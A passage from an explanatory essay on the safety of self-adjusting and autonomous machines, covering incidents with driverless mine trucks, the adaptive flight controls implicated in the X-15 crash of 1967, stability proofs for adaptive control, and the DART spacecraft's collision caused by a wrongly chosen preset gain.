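The simplest remedy, which needs no learning, is a rain gauge beside the road that could automatically lower every truck's speed limit once a certain amount of rain had fallen. That would have removed the delay at Jimblebar, where the control room had to notice the rain and react. But a rain gauge would miss a ramp that a water truck had soaked, and a light shower that is harmless on gravel can make clay slippery.

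A truck could measure the hazard more directly by comparing its wheel speed with its ground speed. If the wheels turn too slowly for the ground speed during braking, they are slipping, and the controller could use the difference to estimate *μ* and set the truck's speed. This has the drawback that Feldbaum described for adaptive control. Gentle driving uses only a little of the available grip, so it gives the controller almost no information about how much is left. Getting that information requires harder braking, which may start a slide on a wet ramp. In a fleet, though, the first truck to slip on a level stretch could trigger a lower speed limit for all the others before they reach the ramp.

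Jimblebar is therefore better evidence against machines that can't measure grip than against letting machines adjust themselves. Both remedies would have the truck do more on its own. A sceptic can still fairly reply that a grip estimate can be wrong. A truck that mistook a soaked road for a dry one and sped up would be more dangerous than a truck with a fixed speed limit. A mine could guard against this by letting the estimate lower the speed but never raise it above a limit that people had set.

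### A turn that was only on the map

Rain at Jimblebar led to damage to two trucks with nobody in their cabs. An earlier collision injured a person. Haight and Burgess-Limerick place it at the same mine on 16 August 2014. WorkSafe WA, the regulator, described it in incident report No. 226, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*.

During a night shift, a control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, and tried to get out of the way when it did. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The collision caused minor injuries to the cart's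 driver and significant damage to the truck.

The truck was following its instructions, and its obstacle detection worked, but too late to prevent the collision. Planners had changed the map but not the road. The cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The 2015 code's list of scenarios to consider includes a virtual intersection that is not marked on the ground. Pascoe and colleagues say that after this collision the industry introduced software that predicts where other vehicles are heading, so that a truck can slow down earlier.

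Incidents with driverless trucks most often involve an encounter with a manned vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the regulator's public summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 incidents with the trucks. Ten were slides on wet roads. In eighteen, a manned vehicle had strayed into the stretch of road reserved for a truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. In one near miss in 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres from a truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the light vehicle's driver trusted the truck to stop. They note that the same behaviour could plausibly kill someone on a wet road.

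### When a stopped truck starts again

*Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), report No. 286 from the regulator, DMIRS, describes another near-accident at a mine. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and two driverless trucks had stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not move by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive them away.

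In fact both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the software was holding the trucks outside those vehicles' safety bubbles. Staff had given instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When someone deactivated the last one that had lost its connection, its bubble disappeared. With no bubbles left to block them, the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

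Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators had not looked at the lights. The trucks were in "exception mode", a pause that can end by itself, but should have been put in "suspended" mode before anyone approached. The regulator, DMIRS, found that staff did not clearly understand the modes, that they could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication faults might have made them less alert to the danger. The trucks could not detect a person about to board. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make them recognisable in the field.

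Restarting stopped trucks has led to incidents elsewhere too. In February 2019, a month before the Jimblebar collision, a driverless truck was reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it. It stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said this was not a failure of the autonomous system. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, pointing to some kind of communication error between the truck and the control room. In October 2018, a worker manually restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of another. This happened because the restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position. A stopped truck is therefore in a safe state only if it cannot move again until a check confirms that the way is clear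 and that everyone knows it is about to move.

### The dispute at Escondida

Workers and mining companies sometimes disagree about whether anyone is at risk, as they did in August 2025 over Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, which BHP runs. In July the company had announced that it had completed a five-year programme to introduce 33 driverless trucks and eight automated drills in one part of the mine, Escondida Norte. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues reported both sides for Reuters in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*.

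A workers' union said that a driverless truck had collided with a mechanical shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. It reported no injuries but spoke of "a huge risk to the safety of workers". Its head, Patricio Tapia, argued that although the trucks have no drivers, people still work in the area, for example maintaining the roads.

BHP replied that one of the two incidents had happened in March. It said the shovel collision had exposed nobody to danger and was still under internal investigation. The company also said it had trained more than 4,800 workers in its automation process and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material is moving in the pit.

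Both parties had something to gain. The union had often criticised BHP and had gone on strike during contract talks, while BHP had just finished an expensive project. Their claims are also partly about different things and could both be true: nobody was near the shovel on 25 August, and road crews enter the same area at other times. A log showing who entered the driverless zone, and whether trucks were moving at the time, would be better evidence than either statement.

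### A driver who could not stop

The strongest reason for taking the driver out of the cab is that drivers can be killed. WorkSafe WA's report No. 267, *Haul truck operator loses control descending ramp on haul road*, describes the death of a man driving a fully loaded Komatsu truck in Western Australia on the night shift of 15 August 2018. The ramp was 1,250 metres long, with a gradient of 8 to 10% and a gentle bend at the bottom. Drivers were supposed to reach the top at 16 km/h and descend at no more than 20 km/h. This truck reached 79 km/h, failed to make the bend and crashed into a windrow.

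The truck's electric braking system could hold its speed downhill, but on a 10% slope it could not slow a loaded truck travelling faster than 25 km/h. Above that speed, only the mechanical service brake could stop the truck, and the recordings show that nobody applied it. WorkSafe WA did not establish why.

A driverless truck that kept to a 20 km/h limit would not have got into this situation, and if its brakes had failed, nobody would have been in the cab. That supports the moral premise about sparing people danger. It gives less support to the claim that the machine must replace the driver, because a device that applied the service brake automatically at 25 km/h might also have saved this man while he was still at the wheel.

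Other dangers to drivers are harder to prevent through engineering. In January 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp, and a tyre exploded, damaging the engine and the empty cab. Mines in the state reported five lightning strikes on haul trucks between 2017 and 2025, two of which made tyres explode, according to WorkSafe WA's *Hazard of lightning strikes on haul trucks* (2026). None caused serious injury.

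### Are driverless trucks safer?

Public data do not allow a general comparison of injury rates between driverless and manned trucks, per hour or per tonne. The 53 incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick found were reported without the hours the trucks had driven. The mining company Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manned ones, but this is the company's own figure and does not cover injuries.

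The best published comparison covers a single mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar. Pascoe and colleagues reviewed 998 truck incidents there from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was changing over to driverless trucks. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only 11% fewer than the 968 for manned trucks, but the kinds of incident differed a great deal. The manned trucks' 566 incidents included 136 injuries to drivers, many to the back, neck or shoulders. The driverless trucks' 432 incidents included three injuries to technicians and 190 cases of a truck leaving its lane.

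These counts allow a rough estimate that the paper does not make. The manned trucks must have driven about 585,000 hours and the driverless ones about 499,000, which gives roughly 233 driver injuries per million hours for the manned trucks and 6 technician injuries per million hours for the driverless ones. The gap is mostly due to driverless trucks having no driver to injure. The table sorts incidents by type, so the three technician injuries would not include an injury in a collision, like that of the water-cart driver in 2014. The table also does not separate out harm to people outside the trucks, which was the union's concern at Escondida.

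The data also have problems. Pascoe and colleagues found many driverless incidents only after widening their search, because the mine had filed them under "financial" instead of "safety". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a fall of more than 90% in the site's incident rate as evidence that automation made it safer. But they report an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole period, while the yearly rates behind the 90% figure never exceed 858. An average cannot be higher than all the yearly rates it covers, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

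Even a sound result from Jimblebar might not apply elsewhere. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched worldwide for detailed descriptions of incidents and found them only in Australia. According to Mining Technology, China's fleet grew from 562 trucks to 2,090 in the year to July 2025, while Australia's grew from 927 to 1,024. The Chinese manufacturers Tonly and LGMG now lead the market, ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. China now has about two-thirds of the world's driverless mine trucks, but the published research barely covers its accidents.

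## The X-15 rocket plane that tuned its own controls

The coal shearer and the haul trucks followed rules whose numbers people had chosen. The third X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, changed its own control gains throughout each flight. It broke up on the last of its 65 flights with this system, killing its pilot, and engineers still disagree about how much the self-adjusting controls were to blame.

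On a typical flight described in *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992), a B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to nearly 14 kilometres and released it. The X-15's engine burned for about 85 seconds, and the plane then coasted to a height of 76 kilometres, fell back into the atmosphere and glided to a dry lake bed in California, all in about 11 minutes. Three of these planes made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. In the first two, the pilot selected the control system's gains. An engine test on the ground badly damaged the third before it flew, and when engineers rebuilt it they installed Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive control system.

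### Why one gain was not enough

The X-15 steered with movable tail surfaces. The two halves of its horizontal tail tilted together to pitch the nose up or down, and in opposite directions to roll the aircraft. The force on such a surface is proportional to the dynamic pressure

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* the speed. On the third X-15's flights, *q* ranged from almost zero to about 90,000 newtons per square metre. Near the top of the arc the tail had nothing to push against, so small rockets, known as reaction controls, turned the aircraft instead.

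An automatic damper measures how fast the nose is swinging and moves the tail to oppose the swing. Suppose a degree of tail movement turns the nose ten times as hard in dense air as in thin air. A gain that gives a mild correction in thin air is then ten times as strong in dense air, where it can set the nose oscillating, while a gain chosen for dense air is ten times too weak in thin air. Pilots still needed the damper, because an aircraft's natural damping weakens as it flies faster. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, calculate that natural damping falls about twentyfold between 200 and 4,000 knots if the dynamic pressure stays the same.

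One solution is a gain schedule, in which engineers work out suitable gains beforehand for each combination of speed and altitude, and the aircraft looks them up as it flies. But a schedule needs reliable air measurements and good knowledge of the aerodynamics, and the MH-96's designers wanted to avoid relying on either.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

The designers wanted the highest gain that would not make the aircraft shake. The system looked for it in four steps.

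1. The pilot's stick requested a rate of rotation. An electronic model calculated how an ideal aircraft would respond to the request.
2. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The MH-96 multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail accordingly.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where the control loop would begin to ring if the gain were too high. Such ringing is the start of a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself.
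4. If the oscillation was weaker than a preset level, a motor raised the gain. If it was stronger, the motor lowered the gain.

The gain therefore rose slowly until the tail began to tremble, and then fell. Engineers normally keep the gain well below the value at which the loop becomes unstable, leaving a reserve called the gain margin. Lorenzo and colleagues point out that the MH-96 was designed to have essentially no gain margin.

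In very thin air even a high gain caused no trembling, so the gain rose to a maximum the engineers had set. They used this as a sign of high altitude. The reaction controls switched on when the average gain passed 90% of its range and off when it fell below 60%, which saved rocket fuel. This method worked only if the air alone affected the gain.

Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970) that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some oscillation at the filter's frequency. Each could lower the gain when nothing was wrong with it. The opposite error was more dangerous. A very large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limits and hide the trembling, so the gain kept rising past the critical value.

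### What 65 flights showed

In the MH-96's favour, NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way at almost all the speeds and altitudes where the tail controls were effective. The plane's handling did not change when technicians added or removed wing-tip pods, or when they once coated one side of the tail with over a centimetre of heat-resistant material. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the plane flyable with aerodynamics that no pilot could have managed unaided. Only two lasting faults affected the system's performance in 65 flights.

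The MH-96 helped most during re-entry. The fixed-gain X-15s were often still swinging when the air thickened and the deceleration built up, and a pilot who tried to stop the swings by hand could easily make them worse. The MH-96 had usually damped the swings before that point. One pilot wrote that it left time for checking the instruments and for "sightseeing". Dana, who flew the X-15, says that the system's blending of tail and reaction controls made the record altitude of 108 kilometres possible.

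But blending the controls was separate from adapting the gains, and several of the features that pilots liked, such as autopilot modes that held the nose at a chosen angle, could have worked with fixed gains too. Pilots rated the fixed-gain and adaptive aircraft about equally except where dynamic pressure was low. Thompson and Welsh noted that fixed gains had been satisfactory beyond six times the speed of sound, and thought a designer should choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler one.

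The flights also revealed problems. In April 1962 Neil Armstrong, on the fourth flight with the MH-96, skipped off the atmosphere instead of descending. Lorenzo and colleagues report that an autopilot mode was opposing his stick. They estimate that the yaw gain was at its maximum for the whole flight and that yaw damping was still poor during the skip, so a higher gain was no longer of much use. NASA found that on two flights the pitch controls used up all the tail's available movement, and the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One cause was a pitch gain far above the critical value.

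### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was to climb to about 76 kilometres and carry out several experiments on the way. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 27 km, electrical arcing in an experiment disturbs the aircraft's power supply. |
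| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, banks further than intended, and the nose starts to drift right. |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged. |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which works the reaction controls directly. |
| 10:33:39 | He says the controls seem "squirrelly". |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. |
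| 10:34:37 | A limit cycle begins, with the tail surfaces moving at their maximum 26° per second. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The arcing lasted nearly three minutes and came from the motor of a probe in a wing-tip pod, which nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight before. Thompson and Welsh explain that the electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gains down. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, where the plane handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the low gains also switched off the automatic reaction controls for most of the unpowered arc, when the tail was useless. During development, engineers had found that a sharp movement of the stick could also lower the gain enough to disengage these controls. They had added a filter and changed the switching logic, but those changes did not protect against the arcing.

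Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the rockets were off. By chance, they had come back on just before each precise manoeuvre he was due to perform, so the aircraft responded. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had selected the one pilots used only occasionally. After he took the left-hand stick, he made corrections that suited the usual mode, which turned the nose further off course. By the time the plane had descended to 73 kilometres, it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

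Ground control had signs of trouble from the start of the arcing. The data from the aircraft became erratic, and Adams reported two malfunction lights. Yet 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". Two seconds after the report, the controller asked him to retract an experiment and turn on the camera.

During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the trembling that would normally have lowered the gains, so the gains rose to their maximum. About ten seconds in, a circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw damper because the aircraft was turning faster than 20° per second. The gyroscope was working, but the circuit could not distinguish a real spin from a faulty reading.

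Adams came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres. Within 24 seconds the plane had fallen to about 18 kilometres, where the air is some 17 times denser, and the pitch gain should have dropped steeply. But the tail began sweeping back and forth through 20 degrees, taking about 0.8 seconds each way, and Thompson and Welsh say that this instability prevented the gain changer from reducing the gain. Because the tail was already moving as fast as it could in pitch, it could not effectively control or damp roll either. The swings grew until the forces exceeded what the structure could bear. Adams could have lowered the gain by hand, but violent forces were throwing him about and no instrument showed a problem with the system.

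### Did the adaptive system destroy the aircraft?

Many control engineers treat the crash as a failure of adaptive control. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) cites it as a disastrous consequence of flying controllers whose stability nobody had proved. A year later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested the idea in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by simulating the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right half of the tail. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, dived into a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed its flight. They concluded that all 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers.

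The simulation does not support such a sweeping conclusion. Adams's tail had not lost 80% of its effectiveness. According to Thompson and Welsh, the arcing lowered the gains and switched off the rockets. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did. An automatic controller stood in for Adams, so the simulation could not reproduce a pilot misreading a display. Among other differences from the MH-96, the modern controller measured more of the aircraft's motion and included a carefully designed non-adaptive controller, which Dydek and colleagues did not test alone. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, which the same three engineers published in 2010, is more cautious. Its abstract describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have" interacted to cause the crash.

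NASA reopened the case in 2014, partly to reduce the risk to future aircraft. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) note that the crash was the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. In a companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) focus on failures of the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, and how these affected the pilot's decisions. They also blame oversights in the design of the displays.

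Barshi and colleagues trace the accident further back, to managers who did not require environmental testing of experimental equipment before it went on the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction. But they also conclude that the MH-96 induced the limit cycle whose loads destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

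These findings are easier to reconcile if the spin and the break-up are considered separately. The electrical fault, the displays and ground control's silence do most to explain the spin, although the MH-96 contributed by switching off the rockets. The adaptive gain does more to explain why the aircraft broke up after Adams had recovered from the spin, but it was not the only cause. Thompson and Welsh say that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this problem. They do not excuse the adaptive feature, however, because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

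### A controller with a stability proof

The MH-96 set its gain by finding the edge of instability. Many later adaptive controllers instead compare the aircraft's response with that of a reference model and change the gain to reduce the difference. An early version of this method, the MIT rule of the 1950s, did not guarantee stability. Annaswamy and Fradkov date the theory that provided this guarantee to the 1970s and 1980s.

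In the simplest case there is only one variable, *x*, the rate at which the aircraft's nose is turning. It obeys

$$\dot{x} = a x + u$$

The dot means "rate of change of", *u* is the control effort from the tail, and *a* is a number that the controller does not know. If *a* is positive, the turning speeds up by itself unless the tail opposes it. The designer would like the aircraft to behave like the model

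$$\dot{x}_m = -a_m x_m + r$$

where *r* is the pilot's command and *a*ₘ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The controller applies *u* = *θx* + *r*, where *θ* is the gain, negative when it opposes the turning. A gain of *θ*\* = −*a* − *a*ₘ would make the aircraft match the model exactly. Since *a* is unknown, the controller measures the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ and changes the gain at the rate

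$$\dot{\theta} = -\gamma\, e\, x$$

The positive number *γ* sets how fast the gain adapts. If *a* is 1 and *a*ₘ is 2, the ideal gain is −3. Suppose *γ* is 4 and the gain starts at 0, with the nose turning at 1 and the model at 0.5. The error is then 0.5, and the gain starts moving towards −3 at 2 per second.

The proof that this works uses a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity, rather like energy, that can never increase. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

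$$\dot{e} = -a_m e + (\theta - \theta^*)x$$

A suitable quantity combines the error with the distance between the gain and its ideal value:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{(\theta - \theta^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot{V} = -a_m e^2 + (\theta-\theta^*)\,e\,x - (\theta-\theta^*)\,e\,x = -a_m e^2$$

The update rule is chosen so that the two terms containing the unknown *θ*\* cancel. *V* can therefore never rise, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. *V* cannot fall below zero, and it keeps falling as long as there is an error. If the pilot's commands stay within limits, the error must eventually shrink to zero. But the gain may not reach its ideal value, because it stops changing once the error is zero.

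### Where the proof fails

The proof relies on three assumptions that don't hold for real aircraft: the tail does whatever the controller commands, nothing else disturbs the aircraft, and the equation leaves nothing out.

Suppose the tail can supply a control effort of at most 1, and the nose is already turning at 1.2. If *a* is 1, the turning speeds up at a rate of at least 0.2 whatever the gain, because even the tail's full effort is too small to stop it. The update rule still keeps strengthening the gain, because it responds to every error by adjusting the gain. In the proof, the rate of change of *V* now has an extra term, equal to the error times the difference between the effort delivered and the effort requested. This term can be positive, in which case *V* may rise.

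A steady disturbance, such as a constant sideways push, causes a slower failure. Let the push add 1 to the aircraft's equation while the pilot commands nothing. The model stays at zero, so the error equals *x*, and the update rule becomes

$$\dot{\theta} = -\gamma x^2$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the gain can only get stronger. Starting from the ideal value, its strength *k* = −*θ* after *t* seconds is roughly 1 + (8 + 12*t*)^(1/3):

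| Time | Strength of gain | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 s | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| 60 s | 10.0 | 0.11 |
| 180 s | 13.9 | 0.08 |
| 290 s | 16.2 | 0.07 |

This drift is harmless in the simple equation, since a higher gain only reduces the error. But suppose the command passes through an electronic stage and then a hydraulic one, each with a tenth-of-a-second lag that the designer left out. A standard stability test shows that the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 16.2, which the drift reaches in just under five minutes. Until then the error keeps shrinking, so anyone judging the controller by its error would think it was improving.

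Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this was a general problem with the adaptive controllers of the time. Two operations in these controllers had infinite gain, so a limited input could produce an unlimited change in the result. A command that oscillated at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could drive up the controller's gain until it excited fast dynamics that the designer had left out of the model. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covered a wide class of adaptive methods, including controllers that first estimate the machine's properties and then tune themselves. The stability proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed machines without the small lags and disturbances that every real machine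 has.

### What limiting the gain can fix

The obvious remedy is to limit the gain. With a limit of 8 in the example, the error settles at 0.14 instead of continuing to shrink, and the gain could still double before the loop became unstable. The controller of Dydek and colleagues applies the limit gradually. Once the gain passes a set size, an extra term in the update rule pulls it back, more strongly as the excess grows.

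Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a related method, projection, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to keep the gain from crossing a boundary. The gain is constant while it is at the boundary, so engineers can analyse the system then with standard fixed-gain methods. Matsutani and colleagues used this to prove that the controller tolerates some unmodelled dynamics, provided it can measure every variable that describes the aircraft's motion. Hussain's thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), derives conditions under which the whole system stays within bounds. It finds that adaptive control has a clear advantage over fixed control when the unmodelled dynamics have little effect.

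Limiting the gain does not help when an actuator has reached its own limit. Dydek and colleagues handle this separately by calculating how much of the error comes from the actuator's limit and adapting only to the rest. Their method covers how far a control surface can move, which they set at 30 degrees either way, but on Adams's last flight the surfaces had reached the limit of how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) addresses both kinds of limit.

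The X-15 also shows how hard it is to choose a limit on the gain. The MH-96 already had one, and all its gains were at that limit during the spin. The limit suited thin air but was much too high for the dense air below. Likewise, if the tail in the example becomes twice as powerful, a gain of 8 acts like a gain of 16 and the loop is on the verge of instability. A safe limit has to fall as the air gets denser, so the control system needs density data, but the MH-96's designers had wanted to avoid depending on air measurements. The design that Dydek and colleagues published in 2010 combined a gain schedule with adaptation. Schedules and fixed gains still depend on people choosing the right numbers, and years after the X-15, NASA's DART spacecraft flew with a fixed gain that was wrong.

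### Assuring flight controls that adapt or learn

Aircraft engineers usually demonstrate that a control loop is stable by showing how much extra gain or delay it can tolerate. Dydek's thesis explains that these margins do not apply to an adaptive controller while its gains are changing, which may be when the aircraft is manoeuvring hard. The thesis proposes a way to calculate equivalent margins by computer, and calls their absence the main practical obstacle to using adaptive control in aircraft. Approving a controller that keeps learning in service is even harder, and European machinery law now has rules for this.

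Some engineers have tested learning controllers on uncrewed aircraft. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight in which a radio-controlled aircraft used its flaps to make itself less stable in roll. The engineers wanted an instability that would double every half second, but the aircraft became only neutral, neither returning to level nor rolling further by itself. The learning controller made large errors at first, but the oscillations died down as it updated its model of the aircraft. A pilot on the ground could also fly the less stable aircraft, with difficulty. The test shows that such a controller can learn quickly in flight but may begin with large errors, which a crewed aircraft close to its structural limits could not withstand.

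Another approach leaves the main controller free to adapt and puts a separate layer between it and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a layer on an F-16 fighter. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In its usual form the rule is

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

with *α* a positive number. If *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and *α* is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres a second when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, but at only 10 when it is 100 metres above. The layer leaves safe commands alone and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. In the flights it kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The operator it supervised was a human pilot, but the method doesn't depend on whether the commands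 come from a person or from a learning controller. It does depend on the aircraft being able to carry out the corrections, and Adams's aircraft, with its tail already moving at full speed, probably could not have done so.

A warning early in the flight might have helped Adams more. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) develops a monitor that alerts a test pilot soon enough to abandon a manoeuvre. Engineers use many simulated flights to set the alarm so that it has a statistically known error rate. That rate holds only if the real flight resembles the simulated ones. An X-15 monitor calibrated this way would have needed simulations of the electrical noise from an experiment's faulty probe, but nobody had tested the probe in the conditions that made it arc.

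## The DART spacecraft that could not take orders

NASA launched the DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft on 15 April 2005 to find another satellite in orbit, approach to within about five metres and manoeuvre around it, all in 24 hours and without human help. It ran into the satellite less than 11 hours after launch. Unlike the MH-96 on the X-15, which changed its own gains in flight, DART used a gain that people had chosen before launch. The gain was wrong, and neither the spacecraft nor anyone on the ground could change it. (A later NASA mission with the same initials struck an asteroid in 2022.)

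Before DART, astronauts had piloted every American docking, as Timothy Rumford of Orbital Sciences noted in *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) Project Summary* (2003). NASA wanted spacecraft that could deliver cargo without a crew. Orbital Sciences proposed DART in 2001 at a cost of $47 million, but the cost had grown to $110 million by launch. The target, MUBLCOM, was a small military communications satellite about 775 kilometres up, also built by Orbital Sciences. It carried reflectors that DART's docking sensor could recognise.

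### A spacecraft with no command link

DART had transmitters to send data to the ground and a receiver for the position data that MUBLCOM broadcast about itself, but it had no means of receiving commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* calls this approach "philosophically consistent" with the aim of demonstrating autonomy. According to eoPortal's *DART*, stations in Alaska, Antarctica and Norway's Svalbard islands collected the spacecraft's data, but nobody could steer or reprogram it after launch.

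Signal delay cannot justify this choice, because a radio signal from the ground reaches a satellite at that height in about a hundredth of a second. DART did have to manage alone between ground stations, since a satellite at that height stays above any one station's horizon for 15 minutes at most. But that does not justify making it unable to receive commands while it passed over them. A command link would not have undermined the demonstration either, just as a candidate who passes a driving test in a car with a second brake pedal has still driven without help if the examiner never touches it.

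### How an estimator weighs its evidence

DART navigated by GPS for most of its approach. GPS readings scatter by several metres from one second to the next, so a spacecraft that steered by the raw readings would fire its thrusters constantly. An estimator smooths them. It first predicts the craft's present position from its last estimated position and velocity. It then compares the prediction, *x*ₚ, with the new measurement, *z*, and moves part of the way towards the measurement:

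$$\hat{x} = x_p + K(z - x_p)$$

The gain *K* sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement. At 0 the estimate stays at the prediction, at 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way, and at 1 it moves all the way to the measurement.

The best value depends on how uncertain the two are. If *P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* the variance of the measurement, the best weighting is

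$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

With typical errors of 3 metres for the prediction and 4 for the measurement, *K* is 9/25, or 0.36. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 2.4 metres, smaller than that of either source alone. A Kalman filter, the estimator NASA used on Apollo, recalculates these variances and the gain during flight, whereas DART used a preset gain.

The formula assumes that errors are random and average out. A bias, meaning an error that stays the same, does not. Suppose an estimator updates once a second and always predicts with a velocity that is wrong by 0.6 metres per second. Let *e* be its position error just before a correction. The correction leaves (1 − *K*)*e*, and the next second adds another 0.6 metres. The error stops growing when

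$$e = (1-K)e + 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{0.6}{K}$$

A low gain therefore leaves a large standing error, but it also filters out more of the random scatter. These are illustrative values, not DART's:

| Gain | Standing error from the bias | Typical random error, if readings scatter by 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 m | 0.7 m |
| 0.1 | 6 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 | 1.2 m | 5.8 m |

Anyone who tested these gains with a perfect velocity would see only the last column, and would choose the lowest gain.

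### A velocity error that kept coming back

DART's main GPS receiver misreported its velocity by about 0.6 metres per second. A NASA investigation board led by the engineer Scott Croomes traced the consequences of this error.

1. DART's estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart, and the software reset itself. It discarded its estimates and started again from the receiver's readings.
2. The reset brought in the receiver's false velocity. A fix for this bug existed, but the DART team had never installed it.
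3. Predictions made with the false velocity drifted away from the measured positions.
4. The gain was too low to bring them back together in time, so the software reset again. This happened about once every three minutes for the rest of the mission.
5. The guidance system fired the thrusters again and again in response to the false navigation data, and used far more nitrogen than planned.

DART took in the receiver's velocity only at a reset, and with a suitable gain it could have corrected the mistake afterwards. The example shows this if the estimator has a second gain, which adjusts the velocity as fast as possible without making it oscillate. With a position gain of 0.1, the position error peaks at 4.4 metres after 19 seconds and then fades. With a gain of 0.01, it would climb to 44 metres over more than three minutes before fading. Suppose the software resets whenever prediction and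 measurement differ by more than 40 metres. The estimator with the higher gain never comes near this limit, but the one with the lower gain reaches it after about two minutes, before it has corrected the velocity, and the reset restores the false value. The board found the same pattern in DART when it analysed data from tests before the flight. The original, higher gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

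### Why nobody found the fault before launch

Late in development, engineers had found and corrected a missing unit conversion in a simulation. They then lowered the gain because the simulations suggested that DART would fly better near its target. But the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly, so the simulations could show the benefit of a low gain but not its drawback. Launch was close, and the team did not test the change properly on the flight hardware and software. The board blamed schedule pressure and said that adequate testing would have revealed the problem.

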